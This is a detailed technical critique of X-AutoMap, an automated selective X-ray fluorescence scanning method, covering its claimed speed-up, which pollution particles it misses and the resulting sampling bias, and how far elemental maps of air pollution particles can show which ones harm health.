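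The table shows the formula's results for a 200 by 200 micrometre area, first with no overhead and then with one minute of overhead per tile.

| Share of area selected | Time, no overhead | Speed-up | Time, one minute per tile | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 hours | 67 | 1.7 hours | 26 |
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 18 | 3.5 hours | 13 |
| 10% | 4.7 hours | 9.5 | 5.7 hours | 7.8 |
| 20% | 9.1 hours | 4.9 | 10.2 hours | 4.4 |
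| 50% | 22.4 hours | 2.0 | 23.5 hours | 1.9 |
| 100% | 44.7 hours | 0.99 | 45.7 hours | 0.97 |

On a sparse sample with 1% of the area selected, one minute of overhead per tile takes more time than the coarse and fine scans combined. On a crowded sample, fine scanning takes nearly all the time, so the overhead hardly matters and the only way to save more time is to select less area. The 20% row comes close to the reported result, but other combinations of selected area and overhead would fit it just as well.

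Scanning a smaller mosaic saves fewer hours, but the speed-up is the same if the particles are equally densely packed and the overhead per tile doesn't change. Deleon and colleagues give 100 by 100 micrometres as the lower end of their typical scan area. At that size, a uniform fine scan takes 11.1 hours and a selective one takes about 2.5, which saves less than nine hours, compared with 34 for the larger area.

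The selected share depends on the rule as well as the sample. On the same filter, a rule that requires a rare combination of elements will give a much larger speed-up than one that requires iron. Because a rule that matched nothing would give the largest speed-up, the figure means little without some measure of what the program captured. The team estimates that the program missed about a fifth of the potential features, so the gain per feature captured is closer to 3.6 than to 4.4.

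The speed-up also depends on how fast the microscope scans. The US Department of Energy's *One Day’s Work in an Hour* describes an X-ray microscope that makes a full 3D image in about an hour, which used to take a day. If dwell times at the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe fell tenfold and the overhead stayed at a minute per tile, the speed-up with 20% selected would drop from 4.4 to about 2.2.

### Other ways to spend ten hours

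A scientist with ten hours of beamtime could also scan the whole area in less detail. A uniform scan with 100-nanometre steps has 4 million points and takes 11.1 hours. With 105-nanometre steps, it takes almost exactly ten hours, about as long as the X-AutoMap run. The uniform scan covers every particle on the patch, and nobody has to write a rule.

The shorter scan time comes with coarser maps. A particle one micrometre across covers about 80 points at 100-nanometre steps and about 310 at 50-nanometre steps. Eighty points may well be enough for counting particles and sorting them by composition, but studies of how iron and calcium are arranged inside a particle use this microscope for the extra detail.

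The other way to cut the uniform scan to ten hours is to keep the 50-nanometre steps and shorten the dwell time to 2.25 milliseconds. This would roughly double the relative noise, which would most harm the measurements of silicon and trace elements. The detector would also have to record points more than twice as fast as in the team's coarse scan.

Selective scanning is the better choice when the particles of interest are rare and their internal structure matters. A uniform scan with wider steps looks like a strong alternative when those particles are common or the scientist doesn't yet know which elements to look for, but the preprint includes no comparison of the two.

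### Comparison with a person who surveys first

Few people would spend 44 hours on a uniform fine scan of a mostly empty filter. Deleon and colleagues acknowledge that most users already survey first and pick regions by hand. The uniform scan is still a useful baseline because anyone can calculate how long it would take, and the result doesn't depend on the operator's skill or fatigue. But the fall from 44 hours to 10 includes the time saved by the coarse-to-fine method itself, which most users already follow.

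Researchers also take a quick overview before a detailed scan in techniques other than X-ray fluorescence. Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Dopant and Strain Architectures in WS2 Nanocrystals Driven by Growth Kinetics*, studied where vanadium collects in single-layer crystals of tungsten disulphide. One of their figures shows an optical image of a crystal, with a black square around the area they mapped by Raman spectroscopy, which uses laser light to measure how atoms vibrate. An optical image is quick to take, while a Raman map needs a spectrum at every point. Because their overview used visible light, the example supports the general practice better than it supports any claim about X-ray surveys.

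Even so, searching by hand can be slow. Teams running semiconductor experiments at synchrotrons often spend a significant part of their beamtime finding the feature they came to measure, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), a report on work at Argonne National Laboratory. This is a general remark from one outlet, with no figure in hours, and finding a single feature buried in a chip is different from finding hundreds of particles on a filter.

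If an expert picked the same regions as X-AutoMap from the same coarse maps, the coarse scan would still take 13 minutes and the fine scans would take just as long. X-AutoMap could save only the time the microscope spends waiting for a decision. That time depends on how the expert organises the work, as the examples below show. The working speeds are invented except in the first row, and X-AutoMap's ten hours are assumed to include a minute of delay per tile.

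| Baseline | Total time | X-AutoMap's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform fine scan, counting only | 44.4 hours | 4.4 |
| Expert picks regions tile by tile, five minutes each | 14.3 hours | 1.4 |
| Expert surveys all tiles, then picks every region in one hour | 9.9 hours | 1.0 |
| The same, but the survey ends at midnight and the expert returns at eight | 17.9 hours | 1.8 |
| Expert scans 500 particles, 30 seconds to pick each, boxes 3 micrometres wide | 9.4 hours | 0.9 |

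The last row is closest to the comparison in the news coverage, because it fixes the number of particles instead of the regions. The expert is slightly faster there only because the invented boxes are smaller than the 4.2-micrometre squares that would fill X-AutoMap's ten hours. An expert who picks the next particle while the microscope scans the current one would be faster still. But drawing 500 boxes by hand is tedious, and most people would stop much sooner. Someone who stopped at 30 particles would need about half an hour of counting, including the survey, compared with X-AutoMap's ten hours, but would get far fewer particles. Hours per particle are therefore a fairer measure than hours per sample.

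Scanning equal numbers of particles doesn't guarantee equally useful results, either. An experienced scientist may recognise after 50 scans that the rest of the filter holds similar particles, and stop. Or the scientist may keep choosing large, bright particles and end up with 500 that represent the sample poorly.

### What a timed trial would add

A trial could replace the invented speeds with real ones. Several experts and the program would get the same coarse maps and the same goal, such as finding particles that contain iron and calcium but no silicon. The organisers would record how long each choice took, how long the microscope stood idle and how much area each participant selected. They would also measure how much the experts disagreed, because Deleon and colleagues call manual selection subjective without measuring how subjective it is.

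Most of this needs no beamtime. The experts could draw their boxes on stored coarse maps, and the team could calculate the scanning time from the formula. To check the quality of the choices, the team could run uniform fine scans on four of the 64 tiles and judge both the experts and the program against these complete maps. Those scans would take 2.8 hours of counting. Timing the program on the live instrument would also provide the missing breakdown of the ten hours.

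### Instrument hours, staff hours and analysis hours

X-AutoMap saves 34 hours of instrument time. At a facility where an average experiment gets about 80 hours, a group could complete one uniform scan of this size or about eight X-AutoMap runs, not counting the time to change samples. That difference could determine whether a study comparing cities or seasons is feasible.

A uniform scan requires no decisions, so a queue could run all 64 tiles unattended. X-AutoMap offers a fourfold speed-up over that scan but needs more staff time, because someone has to write the rule and tune the thresholds. It saves labour only compared with an expert who picks regions by hand, and in that case it may save little or no instrument time.

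Saving labour can still indirectly free up a good deal of beamtime. Coles, Bowerman and colleagues (2022), in *Automation of submicron resolution x-ray spectroscopy measurements and analysis*, expected that with automation, staff would only have to load and remove samples. Measurements could then run overnight or whenever no one was available. An unattended program uses hours when the microscope would otherwise be idle, even if it picks regions no faster than a person.

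The 44 and 10 hours cover only scanning, and analysis takes further hours. The figures therefore don't measure the hours of data processing that EcoPortal wrote in October the tool was likely to save scientists. X-AutoMap should reduce some of the computing after the scan. A uniform scan produces 16 million spectra and the selective run at most 3.7 million, so fitting the smaller set should take less than a quarter of the time. But the time needed to interpret the maps depends on the number of particles. If a scientist spent five minutes on each of 500 particles, that would take 42 hours, nearly as long as the uniform scan.

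## Which particles are missed, and how that skews the sample

Deleon and colleagues estimate that X-AutoMap missed about 20% of the "potential features" in the city air sample. They mainly blame signals too weak for the program to detect and the limits of the selection rules. They consider the loss acceptable because the program saved so much time.

Even though it misses some particles, X-AutoMap captures about three and a half times as many features per hour as a uniform fine scan would. If the losses were random, they would do little harm, because a sample with 20% fewer particles has margins of error only about 12% wider.

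Particles are more likely to be missed if they are small or contain little of the elements in the rule, because their signals are usually weaker. The rule also treats particles differently according to their chemistry. The sample is therefore probably skewed as well as smaller, and the 20% figure doesn't show in which direction or by how much.

### What the 20% counts

Deleon and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 20% or give the counts behind it. In their conclusion they call the missed features "expected" instead of "potential", so perhaps someone looked at the coarse maps and judged what the program should have picked. If so, the estimate leaves out every particle that the coarse scan missed, and the true miss rate is higher. Finding those particles would take fine scans of places the program didn't select, and the team doesn't report any such scans.

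The program can miss a larger share of particles than of features. A feature is a bright patch on a map, and one particle can produce both an iron patch and a calcium patch. If the rule requires both elements, the program misses the particle if it misses either patch. A program that missed 20% of iron patches and, independently, 20% of calcium patches would miss 36% of the particles that contain both elements.

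The program also correctly skips particles that the scientist wanted to exclude, such as mineral dust. But silicon in the window behind a particle can make the program reject one that the scientist wanted. The preprint lists "logic rule exclusions" among the causes of missed features without separating these two cases.

Suppose a filter holds 1,000 particles, and 300 of them contain iron and calcium but no silicon. The program scans 240 of these and 80 others. It misses 60 of the 300, a miss rate of 20%, and correctly skips 620 particles. A quarter of its 320 scans are of particles that don't have the target composition.

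Deleon and colleagues don't report how many of their scans were false selections of this kind, though they could count them from the fine maps they already have. There were probably some, since their published examples include particles with all three elements.

### Counting photons for five milliseconds

The coarse scan spends only 5 milliseconds on each point, so a faint particle may yield very few photons. To measure how X-ray counts relate to the number of atoms, Masteghin, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy*, implanted known amounts of gallium in silicon and counted its X-rays at the same beamline for a second at each point. Each gallium atom per square nanometre added about 0.56 counts a second to a background of about 7.4.

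Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the counts from a pollution particle. A piece of iron oxide 100 nanometres thick has about 4,000 iron atoms beneath each square nanometre of its surface. If iron gives half as many counts per atom as gallium, which is a reasonable guess at 12 keV, the detector would record five or six counts in 5 milliseconds. With a twentieth as much iron, it would average 0.28 counts and record none about three times out of four. The X-AutoMap team used a different detector and perhaps a brighter beam, so its counts could be several times higher.

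Silicon is much harder to detect than iron. A silicon atom absorbs about a tenth as much of a 12 keV beam as an iron atom does, and it releases an X-ray about a seventh as often after absorbing, so it gives roughly 70 times fewer counts. Under the rule "iron and calcium but not silicon", the program misses a particle it should scan when the iron signal is too weak, and scans one it should skip when the silicon signal is too weak.

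The user can lower the threshold to catch fainter particles, but this also lets more noise through. The next table shows this for an invented tile where an empty point averages one count and a point on a faint particle averages four. The table treats each point separately and leaves out the program's later filters.

| Counts needed to pass | Empty points that pass, out of 2,500 | Faint particle points that fail |
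|---|---|---|
| 3 | 201 | 24% |
| 4 | 47 | 43% |
| 5 | 9 | 63% |
| 6 | 1 or 2 | 79% |

None of these thresholds works well, because the two sets of counts overlap too much. Masteghin and colleagues measure the separation as

z = (m₁ − m₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average counts with and without the element, and σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations. They give z = 2 as an example of a workable separation, with an error rate of about 2.3%. For photon counts, σ² equals the average, so the invented tile has z = 3/√5, or 1.3. The value grows with the square root of the dwell time and would reach 2 at about 11 milliseconds.

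Increasing the dwell time in the coarse scan to 20 milliseconds would raise the averages in the example to 4 and 16. A threshold of 10 counts would then miss only 4% of the faint points and let through about 20 empty ones. The coarse scan of the whole area would take 53 minutes instead of 13, adding only 40 minutes to a ten-hour run.

Software can also recover some of the signal. *Self-Supervised Deep-Learning Denoising for X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy with Multi-Element Detectors* (2025) describes a neural network trained on the separate images from each element of a detector. The noise differs between the images but the sample doesn't, so the network can learn to separate noise from signal. It made images of a test pattern and a frozen cell markedly clearer. The X-AutoMap team's detector has four elements, so the method might work on the team's coarse maps, but it can't restore a particle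 that the beam never touched.

### Gaps between the scan lines

The lines of the coarse scan are 500 nanometres apart, so a small particle can lie between them. If the beam moves along continuous lines, the probability that it touches a round particle is (d + b)/500, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the particle's diameter and b is the beam's width, both in nanometres. For a 100-nanometre particle and a 50-nanometre beam, the probability is 30%.

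This is only an illustration, because the result depends on the actual spot size, which the preprint doesn't give. Masteghin and colleagues measured a spot of about 15 by 17 nanometres with the beamline's crossed lenses.

| Particle diameter | 15-nanometre beam | 50-nanometre beam | 100-nanometre beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nanometres | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| 100 nanometres | 23% | 30% | 40% |
| 250 nanometres | 53% | 60% | 70% |
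| 500 nanometres | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when the beam hits a small particle, the signal may be too weak to detect. A continuously moving sample covers 500 nanometres in 5 milliseconds, so a 100-nanometre particle spends only about a millisecond in a narrow beam. The iron oxide in the earlier estimate would give about one count in that time instead of five or six. If the sample stopped at each point, a particle under the beam would stay there for the full 5 milliseconds, but the chance of the 50-nanometre beam hitting it would drop to about 7%.

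The gaps skew the sample towards large particles. Suppose a filter holds equal numbers of particles 100 and 500 nanometres wide, and the program finds every one that a 50-nanometre beam touches. The small ones would make up 23% of the sample instead of half. Halving the coarse step size would double the small particles' chance of being hit, to 60%, and the coarse scan would again take 53 minutes.

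### When one element looks like another

Counting photons in spectral windows can cause false selections, because potassium can be mistaken for calcium, but it can also cause misses. An X-ray entering a silicon detector sometimes makes the detector's own silicon fluoresce. If that secondary X-ray escapes, the detector records the original photon's energy as 1.74 keV too low. For calcium, this produces an "escape peak" at 1.95 keV, close to silicon's own peak at 1.74 keV. If the silicon window is wide enough to include some of the escape peak, a calcium-rich particle can appear to contain silicon, and the program may reject it.

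Spectrum fitting can correct much of this. Yin and colleagues describe a model that adds together a bell-shaped peak for each emission line, the peaks from scattered X-rays, the escape peaks and a smooth background. In its simplest form, each line's contribution at energy E is

A × exp[−(E − E₀)² / 2σ²]

where A is the height of the peak, E₀ its central energy and σ its width. The computer adjusts the model until it matches the measured spectrum as closely as possible.

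The fit can separate overlapping elements because the peaks of each element have a nearly fixed ratio. Potassium's secondary peak, for example, is about a tenth as strong as its main one, so if the main peak has 400 counts, the secondary peak should have about 40. If the calcium window has 100 counts and includes that whole secondary peak, about 60 of them would come from calcium.

Fitting needn't slow the experiment down much. Analysts usually fit the sum of all the spectra first, to set the energy calibration and peak shape. They then hold those settings fixed and run a fast linear calculation at each point to find the peak heights. Yin and colleagues say this second step can be reliably automated. X-AutoMap could take the settings from an early tile and run only the fast calculation on the just 2,500 spectra in each later tile.

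Weak peaks are still hard to fit. Yin and colleagues tested their program, MapsTorch, on about 1,200 old datasets from Argonne National Laboratory's synchrotron. The fitting tool commonly used there sometimes missed small peaks in faint spectra. MapsTorch did better, but its developers still want to improve how it handles overlapping peaks. When a point has only a handful of photons, no fit can reliably tell potassium from calcium. Adding up the spectra from all the points in a blob before fitting would help, since 20 similar points together have 20 times as many counts as one.

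### How a 20% loss can distort the results

Uneven losses change the proportions of particle types in a sample. In an invented example, a filter holds 1,000 particles, and 100 of them are of type A, which is hard to detect. The program finds half of type A and five sixths of the rest, so type A makes up 10% of the particles on the filter but about 6% of those found.

| | On the filter | Found | Missed |
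|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All others | 900 | 750 | 17% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Type A's share | 10% | 6.25% | |

The overall miss rate is 20%, the same as the team's estimate, but type A's share has fallen from 10% to 6.25%. With the same miss rate, that share could be anywhere from zero, if the program missed every type A particle, to 12.5%, if it found them all. Any type that makes up less than a fifth of the particles could be missed entirely without pushing the miss rate above 20%.

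Comparisons between filters are risky for the same reason. Suppose a second filter has the same particles but a more uneven silicon background, and the program finds only 30 of type A. Type A's share drops to 3.8%, and someone comparing the two filters might conclude that the air had changed. In its October report on X-AutoMap's limits, EcoPortal wrote that the system isn't ready to identify reductions in air pollution or major changes in its composition. EcoPortal also mentioned errors with very small particles and brief chemical signals.

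The selection rule can distort results even when the program applies it correctly. If the rule requires both iron and calcium, every selected region should contain both, so the fine scans can't show how often the two elements occur together on the filter. The coarse maps are better for estimating this because they cover the whole area, although they miss some particles.

### Personal bias and written bias

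Deleon and colleagues write that automation reduces user bias, but the only support they give is a citation of another preprint.

Besides being consistent, a written rule allows checks that are impossible with an expert's hunches. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, and a critic could run a different one on the stored coarse maps to see which particles would be added or dropped.

However, the rule still depends on human assumptions, and the program applies any mistake in them to every particle. The city air rule treats iron and calcium without silicon as a likely sign of human activity. As written, it would exclude fly ash from coal-burning power stations and cement dust, though both come from human activity. Fly ash is largely a glass of silicon and aluminium oxides, often with iron and calcium in it, and cement dust is mostly calcium silicates with a little iron. The rule would also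 accept ankerite, a natural mineral that contains calcium and iron but no silicon.

Repeated runs with the same selection rule repeat the same error, so agreement between them can make the result look more reliable than it is. If several experts picked particles by hand, some of their errors would cancel out because their habits differ.

The choice of settings can also reintroduce personal judgement. A user who adjusts the thresholds until the preview shows boxes around the particles they want has more or less picked them by hand.

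### Checking what the program missed

The simplest check is to scan some of the blobs the program rejected. Suppose it rejected 1,500 and the team picks 50 at random. A fine scan of a 3-micrometre square around each blob takes 36 seconds, so all 50 take half an hour. If five of the 50 fit the rule, then about 150 of the 1,500 probably do, give or take about 60. Fine scans of random squares in apparently empty areas would reveal particles that the coarse scan missed.

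Uniform fine scans of four tiles, as in the timed trial, would reveal both kinds of error if the team picked the tiles at random. If each tile holds about ten particles that fit the rule, the four would hold about 40. A measured miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the team could rule out a true rate of 50% but not 30%. A type that makes up a tenth of these particles would appear about four times, too few to estimate its miss rate.

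With enough checks, researchers could correct the skew by weighting each particle according to its chance of detection. In the earlier example, that chance is 50% for type A and 83% for the others, so counting each type A particle as 2 and each of the others as 1.2 gives the true numbers, 100 and 900. But weighting magnifies the uncertainty. A count of 50 is uncertain by about 7, so the corrected figure is 100 give or take 14, even if the detection chances are known exactly. Weighting also can't correct the count for a type if the program finds no particles of that type.

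Random checks are also a slow way to find very rare particles. If one particle in 1,000 is of an unknown kind, 50 random scans have only a 5% chance of including one. A novelty search looks for such particles directly. *Beyond Optimization* (Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated experiments with predefined targets risk missing unexpected phenomena. The team tested an alternative on a microscope that probes a surface with a fine tip, using a film whose electrical polarisation can be reversed by a voltage.

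At each spot, the microscope recorded a curve of the film's response to a changing voltage. The program scored how unusual each curve was compared with the others, used images of the surface to predict where more unusual curves might be, and measured there next. In one version, it also occasionally moved to neglected areas.

Bulanadi and colleagues first tried the method on 10,000 stored curves, with 200 measurements per run. They measured variety by the average spread between the collected curves. Random selection scored 0.140, and a search for one predefined property did no better. The novelty searches scored 0.15 to 0.17, depending on the definition of "unusual". Visiting neglected areas made little difference to the final score.

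That is a modest gain on a very different instrument, but the same idea could work on X-AutoMap's coarse maps. A speck of pure copper, which the city air rule ignores, would get a high score if few other particles contained copper. The main danger is noise. Bulanadi and colleagues warn that noisy data can also look unusual, and they ruled out two of their five scoring methods for this reason. On a map with only a few photons per point, chance fluctuations could easily get the highest scores, so it would make sense to repeat the coarse scan at each candidate before doing a fine one. Particles found this way are also a deliberately skewed sample, so researchers would have to leave them out when estimating how common each type is.

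## What the scans show about pollution particles, and what they leave unknown about harm

The fine scans of the city air sample showed iron, calcium and silicon in three arrangements. In some particles the elements lay side by side but barely mixed, with an iron hotspot next to areas rich in calcium and silicon. In others, all three elements occupied the same places. In the rest, two of the elements overlapped and the third sat apart.

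These are differences in mixing state, the distribution of chemical components within and between particles. Atmospheric scientists often put a number on the "between" part. If p is the mass fraction of each component in a particle, the particle's effective number of components is

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

which is 1 for a pure particle and 2 for an even mixture of two components. Averaging ln D over all the particles, weighted by mass, gives a typical value for a single particle. The same formula applied to the whole sample gives D for the total. The mixing state index is then

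χ = (D_particle − 1) / (D_sample − 1)

For two particles of equal mass, χ is 0 if one is pure iron and the other is pure calcium, and 1 if both are half iron and half calcium. If one is 90% iron and 10% calcium and the other is the reverse, χ is 0.38.

The index treats each particle as uniform, so a particle with iron at one end and calcium at the other gets the same score as one in which the two are thoroughly mixed. The fine scans can distinguish the two cases, but Deleon and colleagues give only examples of the three patterns. They don't say how many particles showed each pattern or how much overlap counted as mixed. A simple measure of overlap would be the share of a particle's iron signal that comes from pixels where calcium also passes a threshold. Even with counts, the proportions would describe only the particles the rule selected, not the filter as a whole.

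Some of the patterns may also come from the method. If 1,000 round particles, each a micrometre wide, landed at random on the 200 by 200 micrometre patch, each would have about an 8% chance of touching or overlapping another. Some side-by-side pairs may therefore have come together on the filter rather than in the air.

A particle that looks fully mixed may also be a clump of separate grains. In *Iron speciation in particulate matter (PM2.5) from urban Los Angeles*, Pattammattel, Leppert and colleagues (2020) used an electron microscope to examine iron-bearing particles. One common kind was a cluster 50 to 500 nanometres wide, made of grains 5 to 100 nanometres across. Measurements taken 50 nanometres apart would blur many of those grains together.

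### How silicon got past the rule

All three patterns involve silicon, which the published selection rule excludes. The team probably ran other rules too, since Deleon and colleagues introduce this one with "for example", but the coarse scan may instead have missed the silicon.

The program could easily have missed silicon that was obvious in the fine scan, because it made its choice from the coarse scan, which collected far fewer photons. A particle a micrometre wide gets about 3 seconds of counting in the fine scan and 16 milliseconds in the coarse one. If the detector recorded 1,000 silicon photons from it in the fine scan, it would have recorded about five in the coarse scan, spread over three or four points and added to whatever the silicon window contributed. The team could probably settle the question from the files saved during the run.

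If the team ran a separate rule for particles with all three elements, the program selected the mixed particles in the images as intended. If the program instead failed to exclude silicon, those particles are selection errors, though still interesting.

The Los Angeles study gives another reason to want the full list of rules. Pattammattel and colleagues show several particles that they attribute to brake wear, or that carry its typical elements:

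- iron oxide with titanium, carbon and silicon
- copper with carbon and silicon, and relatively little iron
- barium and sulphur with copper
- iron, copper and silicon, with some magnesium and aluminium
- zirconium and oxygen with copper, and no measurable iron

None of these, as described, fits "iron and calcium but not silicon", so a rule meant to find human-made particles would miss typical brake debris. Two of the X-AutoMap researchers had identified this debris as a major source of iron in city air.

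### The argument from maps to health

Brookhaven National Laboratory presents the microscope's maps as a step towards learning which particles do the most harm. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Particles in the same air differ in composition.
2. Composition affects toxicity.
3. Nanoscale maps show the parts of the composition that matter.

If all three hold, mapping helps to identify harmful particles.

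There is little doubt that particles differ, since the X-AutoMap images show differences within one small patch and the brake debris shows them in Los Angeles. Their composition also varies by place. Iron made up about 4% of the mass of PM2.5 in the Los Angeles samples, while *Novel Approach to Assess the Toxicity of PM2.5 on a Subway Platform* reports 47% for a Stockholm underground station.

### Does composition affect toxicity?

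Much of the evidence that composition matters comes from measurements of oxidative potential, the capacity of particles to use up antioxidants or to generate reactive oxygen species. These species are unstable, oxygen-containing molecules that can damage fats, proteins and DNA. Lin and Yu (2026) review the research in *Oxidative Potential of Atmospheric Particulate Matter* and conclude that metals such as iron and copper are largely responsible for oxidative potential. Organic matter also affects it, by reacting itself and by altering how the metals react.

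Laboratories can measure oxidative potential without cells. In one test, chemists mix material from the particles with dithiothreitol (DTT), which stands in for substances that protect cells from oxidation, and measure how quickly the DTT is used up. Another test uses ascorbic acid (vitamin C), a major antioxidant in the fluid that lines the lungs. According to *A Quasi-Michaelis–Menten Mechanism Explains the Nonlinear Relationship between Transition Metals and PM2.5*, population studies have linked DTT results to acute heart and breathing problems.

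The relationship with metal content isn't a straight line, however. The mechanism in that title takes its name from an equation for enzymes,

rate = V × C / (K + C)

where C is the concentration, V the maximum rate and K the concentration that gives half of V. In this standard form, doubling the concentration from K to 2K raises the rate by only a third. A particle with twice as much copper as another isn't necessarily twice as reactive.

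The curve also suggests why mixing state might matter. If one spot in the lung receives a concentration of 2K, the rate there is 0.67V. If two spots receive K each, their rates add up to V, so the same amount of metal would produce a higher total rate when spread out. This is only an illustration, and the usual tests can't check it because they pool material from many particles in one liquid.

Results from cells and animals are less consistent. *Iron Speciation in Respirable Particulate Matter and Implications for Human Health* (O'Day, Pattammattel and colleagues, 2022) reports that exposure studies have found inconclusive or conflicting correlations between the bulk composition of particles and the biological response. Pattammattel and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship in the literature between total iron and health effects, although laboratory-made iron particles have caused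 inflammation and genetic damage in cells and animals. Composition very probably affects how harmful particles are, but knowing which elements they contain has not reliably predicted harm.

More evidence supports "iron and copper" than "iron and calcium but not silicon" as a rule for targeting oxidative potential. Iron and copper often occurred together in the Los Angeles samples.

Carbon-based material may be part of the problem. It made up more than 30% of the mass of the Los Angeles particles, but the X-AutoMap maps don't show it, and its chemistry can change in the air. AZoCleantech's *Research Reveals Aircraft Emissions Gain Toxicity Through Atmospheric Chemical Reactions* (2026) describes University of Basel work in which fine particles from aircraft exhaust became more toxic over time. Two particles with identical metal maps could therefore differ in toxicity.

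### One element, many forms

An iron map also leaves out the form of the iron. Pattammattel and colleagues studied this with X-ray absorption spectroscopy at a synchrotron in Stanford, California. They varied the beam's energy around 7.11 keV, where iron begins to absorb strongly, and recorded how the absorption changed. The exact shape of the curve depends on the iron's oxidation state, roughly how many electrons its atoms have given up, and on the atoms around it. The team then looked for the mixture of known compounds that best reproduced the measured curve:

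measured spectrum ≈ f₁ × reference₁ + f₂ × reference₂ + ...

where each f is the share of the iron in that form. They analysed three samples from two places, one beside the international airport and one near a freeway.

| Form of iron | Share of the iron | Likely main source |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrihydrite, a poorly crystalline iron hydroxide | 34–52% | Weathering of the other forms |
| Hematite, an iron oxide | 13–23% | Combustion, mostly in vehicles |
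| Magnetite, a less oxidised iron oxide | 10–24% | Brake wear |
| Iron in layered silicate minerals | 16–23% | Brake pad filler, perhaps with some soil |
| Metallic iron (freeway sample only) | 2–6% | Brakes or engine wear |

The shares are approximate, but the broad result is clear enough. For one airport sample, fitting the part of the spectrum closest to the absorption edge gave 52% ferrihydrite, while fitting the part further above it gave 38%, a gap much larger than the statistical error of either fit.

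O'Day and colleagues compared winter samples taken a week apart in California's San Joaquin Valley. In Fresno, the forms of iron changed although the total mass of particles hardly did. Metallic iron fell from about 32% of the iron signal to about 4%, and iron bound to organic carbon rose from undetectable to about 70%.

O'Day and colleagues think such differences could matter in the lungs because of the Fenton reaction:

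Fe²⁺ + H₂O₂ → Fe³⁺ + OH⁻ + •OH

Iron that has lost two electrons can give up another to hydrogen peroxide, producing a very reactive hydroxyl radical (•OH). More peroxide can return the iron to its earlier state, and the cycle repeats. A metallic core could prolong the cycle by supplying electrons to the particle's surface, until the oxide layer grows too thick. The individual reactions are well known, but O'Day and colleagues propose the sequence in the lung as a mechanism to test.

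The title of the X-AutoMap paper's journal version includes "chemical speciation", which usually means identifying the chemical forms of an element. The preprint's scans can't identify these forms because they all used one beam energy. The Hard X-ray Nanoprobe can do so by mapping the same region at many energies near the element's absorption edge. At 50 energies (a plausible number chosen for illustration), a square 3.5 micrometres on a side would take 41 minutes of counting instead of 49 seconds, and 500 such squares would take 340 hours. X-AutoMap could help by shortlisting regions to scan this way.

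### Solubility and dose

Metals that dissolve in water are easier for the body to absorb. *Changes in Metal Solubility in PM2.5 in Xi’an City* links soluble metals to greater health effects than insoluble ones and notes that acidic particles release more of their metal. Air with more total metal doesn't always contain more soluble metal. In samples from Colorado in 2016 and 2017, the air in downtown Denver contained 181 nanograms of iron per cubic metre, of which about 4% was soluble. The smaller town of Platteville had less than half as much iron, but 12% of it was soluble, so its air had slightly more soluble iron than Denver's.

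The chemical form of a toxic element can affect how much of it becomes available to the body. *Molecular speciation controls arsenic and lead bioaccessibility in fugitive dusts*, a study of mine dust, reports this effect for two such elements. X-AutoMap's beam has just enough energy to detect arsenic in the usual way, but its map would not distinguish an arsenic compound that dissolves in the gut or lung from one that does not.

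A person's dose depends on still more:

dose = concentration in air × air breathed × share deposited × share dissolved

The air at the Los Angeles freeway site contained 202 nanograms of iron per cubic metre. Someone who breathes 15 cubic metres a day would inhale about 3 micrograms. If a third of that settled in the lungs and 5% of it dissolved, the daily dose of dissolved iron would be 50 nanograms, or 500 if half dissolved. The breathing rate and the fractions that settle and dissolve are assumptions. An elemental map does not provide them or the concentration of iron in the air.

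Knowing how much air the scanned patch represented could help researchers estimate the concentration in the air. The Los Angeles samplers drew 9 litres a minute through filters 37 millimetres wide for about a week. If the particles had spread evenly, a patch of 200 by 200 micrometres would hold the particles from 3.4 litres of air, or about seven breaths. Deleon and colleagues don't give the sampling time or air flow for their filter.

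The maps can show which combinations occur in real air, but they can't rank particles by harm. Toxicologists could make test particles with those combinations and expose cells to one kind at a time. Pattammattel and colleagues recommend much the same approach for the different forms of iron.

### What other single-particle methods measure

Automated electron microscopy is the closest alternative for counting particles and sorting them by element. *Ensuring high throughput in all aspects of automated particle analysis* describes the usual steps. The microscope makes an image from electrons that bounce back from the sample, and software finds particles by their grey level and measures their shape. The electron beam then makes each particle give off X-rays, which identify its elements, and the software assigns the particle to a class.

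This can be very fast. In *Fast automatic analytical particle analysis using an AI guided smart scan strategy*, researchers measured more than 4,000 silver-palladium particles in 23 minutes, while a full map would have taken over a day. Their rate was about 10,000 particles an hour, compared with roughly 50 for X-AutoMap if the reported figure of 500 is right. But bright metal particles in titanium oxide are an easier target than city dust. For air pollution, *Advancing Source Apportionment of Atmospheric Particles* combines automated electron microscopy with machine learning to trace particles to their sources by size, shape and chemistry.

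Electron microscopes are less sensitive to trace elements because their beam produces a strong X-ray background, which typically hides elements that make up less than about 0.1% of a particle. An X-ray beam produces much less background, so it can reveal far smaller traces. Many electron microscopes also need a high vacuum, in which some of a particle's organic matter and ammonium nitrate evaporates.

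Soft X-ray spectromicroscopy shows the chemistry of carbon and the form of the iron, which X-AutoMap's maps do not. It uses lower photon energies and measures how much of the beam passes through the sample. In *Antarctic glaciers export carbon-stabilised iron(II)-rich particles to the surface Southern Ocean*, researchers imaged each region at 280 and 290 electronvolts, just below and above the point where carbon starts to absorb strongly. Absorption is ln(I₀/I), where I₀ is the beam's intensity before the sample and I is its intensity after. Subtracting the lower-energy absorption image from the higher-energy one leaves mainly carbon. The researchers did the same for iron at 705 and 711 electronvolts.

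The method is slow. That study, which examined particles from seawater, used 30 pairs of such maps, collected in sessions of three and five days. In the Los Angeles work, Pattammattel and colleagues found that about 72% of the carbon signal from a clump of particles came from carboxylic acid groups, a sign of oxidation. But the iron signal was too weak for them to identify the form of iron in individual spots. The X-rays also have to pass through the sample, which rules out thick particles.

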